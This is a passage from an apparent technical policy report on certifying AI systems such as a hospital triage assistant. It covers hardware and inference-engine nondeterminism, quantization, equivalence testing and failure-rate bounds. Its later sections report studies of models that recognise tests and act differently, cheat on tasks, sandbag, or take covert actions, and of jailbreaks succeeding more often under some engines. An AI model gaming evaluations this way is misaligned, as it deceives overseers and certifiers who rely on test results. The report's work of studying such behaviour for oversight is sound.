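Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a Brussels think tank, points out that suppliers can influence in advance which changes will require a new assessment. Later changes are judged against the initial assessment, so a supplier that defines it broadly will need fewer new ones. A triage supplier could include all 72 combinations of GPU, precision, engine and driver from the start and pay for the testing once. Schnurr also describes a case where the definition of substantial modification works badly. A vendor replaces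 the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes considerably. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what was anticipated in the first assessment.

Another of Schnurr's examples describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates the risk of surgery, and its score feeds an anaesthesia adviser and a ward alarm. Its vendor recalibrates the score under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. That update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm's makers tuned it to the old scores, so it may now miss patients even though nobody has changed it. Likewise, a joint certificate covers the triage assistant but not the bed-planning program that reads its urgency levels.

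As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until they appear, the supplier of a self-assessed system is the first to judge whether its own change requires a new assessment.

### How far a certificate travels

A certificate or declaration under the AI Act is valid in every EU member state. A non-EU certification body can do the work of a notified body only if its country has an agreement with the EU.

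Computer security has a much wider arrangement, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, whose members are government agencies from about thirty countries. When one member's scheme certifies a product, the others accept the result without repeating the evaluation, but only up to a certain evaluation assurance level. These levels run from 1 to 7 and measure the rigour of the examination rather than the strength of the product. Since 2014, members have recognised certificates only up to level 2, or up to level 4 if the product follows a protection profile that an international group of experts has developed under the arrangement.

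Members don't have to accept each other's certification beyond these limits, and recognition doesn't oblige a government to buy the product. Members can also refuse recognition for reasons of national security. The limits matter for a GPU because evaluations that test resistance to skilled attackers usually exceed them. A Japanese hospital could rely on a German certificate showing that evaluators had checked the chip's basic security functions, but perhaps not on one showing that the chip withstands an expert with laboratory equipment.

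The EU went further for its own members with EUCC, its certification scheme based on Common Criteria, which has applied since February 2025. The Commission's 2024 implementing regulation rules out self-assessment. The scheme has two levels, "substantial" and "high", and every member state must recognise its certificates, including those for products that need demanding evaluations, such as smart cards. At the "high" level, a national cybersecurity authority issues the certificate itself or authorises another body to do so. Certificates from outside the Union again need an agreement to be recognised.

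Under Article 42 of the AI Act, an AI system certified under a European cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements as far as the certificate covers them, once the Commission has published a reference to the scheme. The certificate has to cover the AI system, so one for the GPU alone would at best contribute part of the evidence. It wouldn't help show that the model recognises a stroke.

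No equivalent of the Common Criteria arrangement covers judgements about how a model behaves. Laboratories in two countries can check a chip against the same numbered requirements, but triage is harder to standardise because hospitals use different urgency scales and patients describe their symptoms in different languages. A foreign authority could reuse the evidence about the hardware runtime but might still have to test the model's answers itself.

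### A permit for each deployment

*AI Deployment Authorisation*, which a single researcher published in January 2026, proposes that countries share evidence while each makes its own decision. It would replace general approval of a model with a permit for one system, in one jurisdiction and for one use. It describes a deployment in six parts: the model, the data, the actions it can take, the role of human staff, the controls for stopping it, and the intended use.

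The system gets five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, control and auditability. In safety-critical uses, each score and the lower end of its margin of error must reach the jurisdiction's threshold. Suppose the triage assistant scores 92, 88, 85, 58 and 90, and every threshold is 70. The average is 82.6, but the assistant does not get the permit because it scores only 58 for control. A score of 74 with a margin from 68 to 80 would also fail.

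The software checks that all required evidence is present and unaltered before scoring begins. The possible outcomes are approval, approval with conditions, and denial. The certificate records the permitted scope, the policy version, any conditions and an expiry date. A hospital in France and one in the United States could submit the same evidence and face different thresholds.

The proposal defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but requires a high score to pass. A higher score must therefore mean less risk, but the paper doesn't explain this. The six-part description leaves out the chips and the inference engine, so a joint certificate would need a seventh part. The paper reports no trial of the system and offers no evidence that anyone can measure "alignment" on a scale of 100 reliably enough to justify a legal refusal.

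The paper also gives little thought to the issuer's incentives. It lists the "economic rents" that would follow once certificates became indispensable as one of the strategic advantages of controlling the scheme. For a regulator, those rents would be a reason to keep a private company from becoming the only issuer. Insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators could all end an authorisation, yet everyone is supposed to see a single authoritative status, and the paper doesn't explain what happens when they disagree.

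### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has used public certifiers, delegation to manufacturers, amended certificates and recognition abroad for decades, and the 737 MAX severely strained all four. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the aircraft in March 2017 by amending a certificate from 1967. Its rules for changed products let a manufacturer keep older requirements for parts that a change doesn't affect, and sometimes for affected parts if meeting the newer requirements would be impractical.

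The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down based on data from a single sensor. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

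The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Roughly 1,500 Boeing employees acted on the agency's behalf, supervised by an FAA office with a few dozen staff. The US House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, cites an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents in this role reported undue pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions, concluded in 2019 that FAA specialists would probably have examined MCAS separately if they had fully known how it worked. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived an FAA group about the extension of MCAS to low speeds. That group decided on pilot training.

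Delegation is normal in aviation because manufacturers have expertise that regulators can't match, and the industry's safety record under it had been good. The failure in this case was in the flow of information about a change that looked small. Congress kept the system in 2020 but required the FAA to individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

The triage assistant could go wrong in a similar way. Its supplier might move the model to a cheaper GPU at 4-bit precision, find that it now underrates chest pain, and add a filter that raises the urgency whenever the word "chest" appears. This small addition would then determine the answer for some of the sickest patients, and it would fail when a nurse writes "pressure behind the breastbone". A certifier that looked only at the filter would not learn why it was added. The supplier should therefore have to report each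 change and the reason for it, and the certifier should retest the whole assistant.

By this standard, the AI Act's internal control is weaker than the system that approved the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA kept the final decision, while the supplier of a self-assessed triage assistant needs nobody's approval before selling it.

The crashes also tested whether other aviation authorities would keep relying on the FAA's approval of the MAX, as they largely had until then. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, while the FAA told other authorities that it remained airworthy. Britain, Australia, Singapore and the EU followed China on 12 March, and Canada and the United States on 13 March. The dates for the return to service varied more. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020, the EU's agency did so in January 2021 after its own review, and the Chinese authority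 cleared the aircraft in December 2021.

For two days, the same type of aircraft could fly in some countries but not in others, and the authority that issued the original certificate was among the last to act. An internationally recognized AI certificate would need to allow for the same situation. Each country's authority should be able to stop the use of a certified configuration in its own territory without waiting for the issuer, and it would have to be clear which authority's decision a hospital's verifier follows.

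## Testing the model on the hardware it will run on

The supplier of the hospital's triage assistant probably already has test results, but its engineers may have scored the model at 16 bits on a rented GPU, using a research library instead of the hospital's inference engine. The certifier has to decide whether those scores also hold for the 8-bit copy on the hospital's eight B200s. Research from 2026 suggests that switching between NVIDIA GPUs usually matters least of these differences. The engine's settings and the compression method can change a model's behaviour far more.

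### Why the same weights give different answers

A chip stores only a limited number of digits for each value, so it rounds after every addition, and the total can depend on the order in which it adds. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

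To compute one value inside a language model, a GPU adds up thousands of products, splitting the sum among many small units and then combining their partial results. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that NVIDIA's libraries split the sum differently on different types of GPU. The units that multiply matrices, called tensor cores, also round in ways that NVIDIA does not document and that changed between generations. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the hardware fixes the order of addition inside a tensor core, and software sets it at every level above. Some GPU programs add partial results in whatever order they finish, so even one machine may not produce the same result twice.

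The batch of requests that an engine processes together can also affect the model's answers. *CoRun* (2026) describes GPU programs that split the same sum differently when the batch size changes. A nurse could therefore get a different answer to the same question on a busy night than on a quiet one.

The rounding differences are tiny. Cooper and colleagues ran the same 32-bit calculations on three types of NVIDIA GPU. When two GPUs disagreed, most values differed, but by no more than about five millionths of the size of the output. Rounding at 16 bits is roughly ten thousand times coarser, which is enough to matter when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely. The engine then picks different tokens on different machines, and because each later token depends on the earlier ones, the answers drift apart. Verma found that, within a single engine, changing only the attention backend, the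 routine that computes how much each earlier token matters to the next one, altered the text on 39 to 55% of prompts. In triage, near-ties are probably most common for patients on the border between two urgency levels.

Cooper and colleagues also built a remedy, ReproFuse, which always adds in the same order and avoids the tensor cores. It produced identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100 in all seven test cases, at 1.17 to 3.1 times the speed of the best earlier method. It covers only the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, and they did not test it on the hospital's B200. If someone extended this approach to a whole engine, a certifier could test the model on one type of GPU and apply the results to the others.

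They also found a cause of divergence unrelated to arithmetic. Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, so when their runs on different GPUs fell on different days, the answers to as many as 37.6% of prompts diverged for that reason alone. Listing the template's digest in a certificate would not reveal this, because the template file stays the same while the date it inserts changes.

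### Engine defaults

The survey and the engine comparison that Verma cites come from Pape, Evertz and Schönherr's *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026). They ran five open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, in five popular engines and in Hugging Face's transformers library, which served as the reference. To isolate the engine's effect, they used one H100 GPU, kept the weights at 16 bits, formatted the prompts themselves, sent one question at a time and had every engine pick the most likely token. They tested the models on maths, science, factual recall and programming.

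The gap was widest in maths, on the same 1,319 school-level problems that Verma used. The model was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1. Pape and colleagues then repeated the maths test on an L40, a GPU with a different architecture.

| Engine | Maths score on H100 (%) | Maths score on L40 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47 | 78.01 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 78.54 |
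| SGLang | 78.24 | 78.92 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 78.24 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 73.31 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 61.71 |

On the H100, Ollama scored 16.6 points below the reference. Switching GPUs moved no engine's score by as much as 0.7 points.

Most of the gap came from two of Ollama's defaults. Ollama adds an extra start-of-text token to the prompt, even when the user has told it to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing the token raised the score by 7.35 points. Ollama also applies a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens that have already appeared. This hurts on maths problems, because a solution has to repeat the same numbers, and switching the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. LMDeploy adds the same extra token, and removing it recovered 4.70 of the 4.93 points between LMDeploy's score and the reference.

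The hospital's list includes the engine's start-up options, but the engine uses defaults for any settings those options leave out. The certifier should therefore have the engine print every setting it is using and put the full list in the certificate. For the triage assistant, a default repetition penalty missing from the hospital's list could discourage the model from writing "chest pain" a second time.

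After Pape and colleagues corrected the defaults, smaller differences remained, with no consistent direction. LMDeploy, for instance, chooses arbitrarily between tokens with equal scores. When the researchers made it choose as the reference does, the distilled model's science score fell by 3.54 points, or seven questions out of 198. Prefix caching, which reuses earlier work when several prompts begin with the same text, also causes differences. The triage assistant starts every prompt with the same instructions, so its engine would probably use prefix caching constantly.

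Average scores also understate how often answers differ. Ollama and the reference gave different answers to 27.37% of the maths problems, while their scores differed by 16.6 points. For three of the five models, however, the maths scores from all six programs were within 0.4 points of each other. The program's effect on scores depends on the model, which is a reason to test each one.

Pape and colleagues also sent two of the models a standard set of harmful requests, phrased to get past their safety training. Llama 3.1 8B resisted almost all of them in every engine. About half succeeded against the distilled DeepSeek model under vLLM, and the success rate for that model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. A supplier could therefore truthfully report a safety test run on one engine and sell a less safe product that uses another.

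### Different GPUs, different chips

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, compared the tokens a small model produced on two GPUs. They had first tested the model, which was tuned on the biology of ageing, on an NVIDIA RTX 5090. In October 2026 they reran it on an RTX PRO 6000 with the same software, requests and questions, and with a server mode that removes the effect of batch size. The two GPUs produced different tokens in about 58% of calls, but the accuracy of each set-up changed by at most one percentage point. Xu and Chen recomputed only nine of the first study's 19 conclusions for this model, and all nine held.

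A hospital that demanded identical wording would have rejected the second GPU for no good reason. But the comparison covers only one model with 1.7 billion parameters on two GPUs of the same generation, and Xu and Chen present it as descriptive. Stable averages can also hide changes in individual cases. Another small model answered the same 799 multiple-choice questions on both types of GPU. Its two answers were both right or both wrong on 92.2% of the questions, but it chose the same option on only 79.7%. Xu and Chen suspect that the change of GPU caused the differences, though they did not test that explanation. In the hospital, some patients could likewise receive a different urgency level while the overall score stays the same, so the certifier should count them.

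All of these GPUs came from NVIDIA. Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer documents. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour the system misrouted 16% of the model's requests. For Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud, the share peaked at 0.18%.

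The second fault was a wrong setting on the TPU servers, which made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

The third involved the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Some steps on the TPUs ran at 16 bits and others at 32, so they could produce different most likely tokens, and the engine sometimes dropped the most likely token. Anthropic had worked around this since December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. That exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on a CPU. Whether the bug appeared also depended on whether debugging tools were running.

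Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the faults because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and the test scores were too noisy to show a small decline. The company replaced the shortcut with an exact method, developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

If those servers had been under a joint certificate, attestation could have shown at most that the software had changed, and only if the reference values included the compiler's output. To find such faults, the hospital's certifier would have to test the model on the same chips, with every batch size the engine will use.

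### Fewer bits

Two copies of a model compressed to the same number of bits can behave quite differently. Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile AI Factory*, compressed one small model to 4 bits in three ways and tested each version on sorting messages into 151 categories. The version made with llama.cpp's usual method scored 0.767 out of 1. The default method of MNN, an engine for phones, gave 0.659, and a more careful method in MNN gave 0.747. Repeated runs normally vary by about 0.015. MNN's default rounds every weight in the linear layers to 4 bits in large blocks, while llama.cpp uses smaller blocks and keeps the most sensitive layers at 6 bits. With a model ten times larger, the gap between the first two methods shrank to 0.018.

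In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) looked for compressed models whose general quality held up while their safety behaviour got worse, which is harder to notice than a drop in the main score. The study tested 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The quality tests measured how coherent the answers were and how closely they matched reference texts. The safety tests covered truthfulness, bias, resistance to manipulation and refusal of harmful requests. A version counted as a "hidden danger" if, compared with the uncompressed model, its refusal rate fell by at least ten points while its quality improved or fell by no more than two points.

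| Compression method | Versions tested | Hidden dangers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 bits, GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 5 | 3 |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 6 | 4 |

The worst case was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, compressed with GPTQ. Its quality score rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate fell by 68 points. Language models graded the answers and no human checked the grades, but when a second, stronger model regraded 11,470 of the answers, every case classified as a hidden danger kept that classification.

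The 8-bit results are encouraging for the hospital, but Kadadekar tested only one 8-bit format, tested AWQ and GPTQ only at 4 bits, and used models at most about a tenth the size of the triage assistant. A triage model's equivalent of a refusal might be to say that it cannot judge a case and that a doctor must come at once. A compressed copy might do this less often and still write fluent, sensible advice about sprained ankles. The certifier should therefore repeat the safety tests on the exact compressed files, even if every quality score is unchanged.

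### The target computer in aviation

Avionics engineers have long assumed that a program can pass its tests on one computer and fail on another. Their main software standard is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. Aviation regulators accept it as a way to show that airborne software is fit for use. It sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety.

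The "target computer" is the one that will be installed in the aircraft. DO-178C recommends testing the finished program on that computer, in conditions close to those on board. Engineers may do much of the testing on an emulator or an ordinary computer, but they must run selected tests on the target because some errors appear only there. For example, the program may miss a deadline, run out of memory, or compete with another program for the same data connection. A manufacturer that moves the software to a new processor must repeat the tests of hardware and software together. A new compiler or new compiler options can also invalidate earlier results if they change the compiled program.

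Under the same approach, the supplier's 16-bit scores from a rented GPU would be treated like results from an emulator. They could support much of the case for the triage assistant, but the certifier would still want selected tests on the hospital's own configuration. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes that certifiers also examine how a system handles equipment failures and invalid inputs. In the hospital, this would mean disabling a GPU mid-answer, filling the memory, and sending a patient history too long for the model.

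The comparison with avionics does not hold for what counts as a correct result. Engineers derive the expected output of an avionics test from a written requirement, but a triage model can word an acceptable answer in many ways, and nobody can trace its individual weights to a requirement.

A joint committee of SAE International, a US standards body, and EUROCAE has been working on this problem since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control, and its central idea is close to a joint certificate. The developer has to demonstrate the safety of a whole "machine learning constituent" as a single unit. A constituent consists of one or more models and the data processing they need, implemented in hardware or software. In its slides, the committee also classes graphics processors as "random hardware", apparently meaning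 parts that may fail by chance. That description fits a broken memory chip better than it fits rounding differences between two working GPUs.

Even if hospitals adopted the first edition, it would probably exclude the triage assistant. It covers only models that learned from labelled examples and do not change in use. It leaves reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to refine language models, to a later edition. It also goes no higher than level C, which leaves out the two levels for the most dangerous failures, and it does not cover information security.

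The committee planned to publish the document in June 2026, after receiving about 1,800 comments in a first ballot. In late October, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA, the European aviation regulator, is also still working on its AI rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

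### How many answers an equivalence test needs

Suppose doctors have tested the triage assistant on a reference runtime and found harmful advice in 2% of its answers, and the supplier now wants approval for a second runtime. If the supplier ran 200 cases on each and got 4 harmful answers on the first and 8 on the second, the difference would not be statistically significant, although the rate had doubled. A test this small would usually miss such an increase, so a report of no significant difference would be weak evidence that the second runtime is as safe as the first.

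An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The certifier assumes that the new runtime is worse by a stated margin and approves it only if the results make that assumption implausible. Strictly speaking, the version here is a non-inferiority test, because nobody would object if the new runtime turned out to be safer. The certifier has to settle four numbers in advance:

- The rate of harmful advice on the reference runtime, *p*, is 2%.
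- The largest tolerable rise is one percentage point, to 3%.
- A runtime whose rate really is 3% may have a 5% chance of approval. For a one-sided test, this gives the statistical factor 1.645.
- A runtime that is exactly as safe as the reference should have an 80% chance of approval, known as the test's power. This gives the factor 0.842.

The number of answers that each runtime must produce is then:

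n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.01²

n = 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 6.185 / 0.0001 ≈ 2,425

The term p(1 − p) measures how much chance affects a yes-or-no result, and the 2 is there because chance affects both runtimes. If the reference runtime gave 49 harmful answers out of 2,425, the new one would pass only if it gave 56 or fewer. The 3% limit alone would allow 72, but the cutoff is lower because the certifier must allow for luck.

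Across the 72 configurations that the supplier wants to sell, the test needs 174,600 answers. Doctors who spent two minutes on each would need 5,820 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. Stricter requirements quickly raise the cost:

| Tolerated rise | Power | Answers per configuration | Answers for 72 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 80% | about 2,400 | about 175,000 |
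| 1 point | 95% | about 4,200 | about 306,000 |
| 0.5 points | 80% | about 9,700 | about 698,000 |

With a margin of one percentage point, a hospital that sees 10,000 emergency patients a year would be accepting up to 100 more harmful answers. Xu and Chen also set a margin before their main tests, at five percentage points of accuracy. That is reasonable for an exam but too wide here, because it would let the rate of harmful advice rise from 2% to 7%.

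The certifier can avoid most of the doctors' work. Testing only the twelve configurations that include every pair of choices would leave doctors 29,100 answers to review, which would take 970 hours. Doctors could reduce the work further by agreeing once on the right urgency level for each of the 2,425 cases, which would take about 81 hours at two minutes per case. A program could then count how often each runtime's level was dangerously low. Doctors would still have to read the accompanying advice, but they could concentrate on cases where it differed in substance from the reference.

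Testing both runtimes on the same patients can also reduce the number of cases needed. The formula becomes n = d × 6.185 / 0.0001, where *d* is the share of cases in which exactly one runtime gives harmful advice. If the two runtimes' mistakes were unrelated, *d* would be 3.92% and the test would again need 2,425 cases. If they mostly failed on the same patients and *d* were 1%, about 620 cases would be enough. The approximation is rough at that size, because exactly one runtime would fail in only about six cases, so a careful certifier would use an exact test and a few hundred more cases.

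With 80% power, a fifth of the runtimes that are as safe as the reference will fail by chance. If all 71 of the others were equally safe, about 14 would fail. The supplier will want to retest, so the certifier needs a rule for retests before testing starts. A runtime with a true rate of 3% has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with fresh cases. It would be fairer to allow one retest with a larger sample, and to judge the combined results of both tests against a stricter limit set in advance.

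The certifier should also compare every new runtime with the original reference. If it compared each one with its predecessor, small rises could add up. Three successive changes could take the rate of harmful advice from 2% to nearly 5% without any single step exceeding the one-point margin.

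## Deciding what the certificate may claim about behaviour

An equivalence test can show that the triage assistant makes about as many harmful mistakes on the hospital's eight B200s as on the reference runtime, but the certifier still has to decide what to promise about those mistakes. A cautious certifier might promise only that the server runs the tested files, while the supplier's sales team would like the assistant certified as safe.

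### Four claims of rising strength

The certificate could make any of the claims below, each stronger than the one above it.

| Claim | What it would state about the triage assistant | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | This server runs the configuration that the certifier tested | Digests of the tested files and attestation from the server |
| Test result | This configuration gave harmful advice in 49 of 2,425 listed cases | The cases, settings and scoring rules, and a record of every run |
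| Failure rate | Fewer than 3% of answers about adult emergency patients contain harmful advice | A random sample of real cases, reliable grading, a statistical bound and checks during use |
| Safety | The assistant is safe to use | All of the above, a study of how staff use it and what happens when it fails, and a decision about how much harm is acceptable |

Machines can check the identity claim without human judgement. A test result describes the past, so it stays true however the assistant performs later, but a failure rate is a prediction about patients the assistant was not tested on and can become false when the patients change.

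Test scores alone cannot establish that a model is safe, because safety also depends on how people use the model and what risks they accept. A triage model is less dangerous when the nurse using it overrules its bad suggestions than when the nurse accepts them all. Someone also has to decide how many missed heart attacks are tolerable in exchange for shorter queues. A certifier would do better to leave out the word "safe" or define it as meeting a published list of requirements.

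### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose doctors read 3,000 of the assistant's answers and find no harmful advice. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not appear in the sample. If the true rate is *p* and failures are independent, the chance of 3,000 clean answers is (1 − p)^3,000. The certifier looks for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05

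p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1%

If the true rate were higher than 0.1%, at least 95% of such tests would have turned up a failure, so the certifier can state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean answers gives the approximate upper limit.

A service that gives 100,000 answers a day could still produce 100 failures a day at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The real number may be far lower, but 3,000 answers are too few to show it. Showing a lower rate requires checking more answers, which quickly becomes expensive if a doctor needs two minutes for each one.

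| Answers without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures a day in 100,000 answers | Doctors' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 | 100,000 |

A single harmful answer among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%. If the supplier fixed the fault, the changed configuration would need a new test on fresh cases.

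The failure rate in a small group of patients could also be much higher than the overall bound. If only 60 of the 3,000 patients had heart attacks, a test with no failures would limit the failure rate among them to just under 5%. The certifier should therefore include many more heart attacks and strokes than a hospital normally sees, and report a separate bound for each. Missed harmful answers also raise the overall bound, from 0.1% to 0.125% if the doctors notice only 80% of them.

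### Open-ended use

These bounds apply only to the kind of use from which the certifier drew the sample. A general-purpose language model accepts any text, so no complete list of its uses exists. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so the company relies on tests as proxies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. Limited use by OpenAI's staff revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

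People also find new ways to prompt a model after its release. From 2022, many users got better answers to maths problems from existing models by asking them to reason step by step. The weights had not changed, so every digest would still have matched. New prompts can also get past a model's safety training, and tests run before those prompts were found would not have included them.

The hospital can make the failure rate easier to estimate by limiting how the model is used. Nurses could enter symptoms, age and vital signs in a form, and the software could accept only one of five urgency levels and a short explanation from the model. The certifier could then sample completed forms. Even so, a heatwave or a new virus would change the mix of patients, so the claim needs an expiry date and regular checks on the answers the model gives in use.

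### Models that recognise tests

A sample can mislead even if it represents the patients well, because some models detect that they are being tested ("evaluation awareness") and behave differently.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured how well the internal activity of six open-weight models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, separated test questions from real users' prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer. Some of that signal may reflect differences in style between exam questions and ordinary chats. When the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed the test. A certifier who reads only the answers would therefore miss most of what the internal activity suggests.

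How often a model identifies tests when asked and how often it mentions the possibility unprompted can move in opposite directions. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute asked two Anthropic models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but raised the possibility unprompted in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

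A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a certifier when it changes the model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a test that gave Claude Fable 5.2 an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one artificial task.

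OpenAI's researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, though the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. This may be partly because models misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed its purpose correctly, but in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped to compare models.

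Since the error can go either way, a certifier can't correct for it with a fixed safety margin. The size of the error is also hard to learn from published audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a choice it made. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how that belief changed the choices.

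A safety improvement can also look larger than it is if the model recognises tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that cut covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in the o3 model. The company warned that better recognition of tests might explain part of the drop. In tests of dangerous abilities, a model might underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises this possibility. If a model is sandbagging, its low score on a weapons test is poor evidence that it lacks the skill.

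Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. Certifiers should also be able to decline to give a verdict.

None of these experiments measured medical advice, and a nurse's short note offers fewer signs of a test than a simulated office full of invented emails. The certifier can remove more of these signs by sending anonymised notes from past patients through the normal interface, with their abbreviations and typing errors left in. In *Towards a Secure Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Elahi, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a tool that keeps testing a system after deployment, using disguised, randomly chosen inputs at random times. Doctors could compare the hospital's results from such tests with a random sample of live answers.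 If the two differed substantially, the certifier should withdraw the failure-rate claim.

### Volkswagen's certified diesels

Car regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. To sell a new model in the United States, a car maker needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency. For the certification test, cars run on rollers in a laboratory, following published speed patterns, while instruments measure the exhaust. The certificate covers cars built as the maker described them in its application. The maker must disclose any software that weakens the emission controls in normal driving.

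From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with undisclosed software that used the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect a laboratory test. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, commissioned West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests. California's regulator began its own investigation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but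 their emissions on the road remained too high. Regulators then withheld approval of Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015.

About 11 million cars worldwide contained such software. The chief executive resigned, and in 2016 the company agreed to a US settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, much of it for buying back or repairing cars. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges and pay a further $4.3 billion in penalties. The EU added road tests with portable equipment to its approval procedure from September 2017.

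An identity claim and a test-result claim could both have been true of these cars, while a claim about emissions on the road would have been false. The cars on the road ran the same software as the cars that passed in the laboratory, so attestation would have found matching digests every time.

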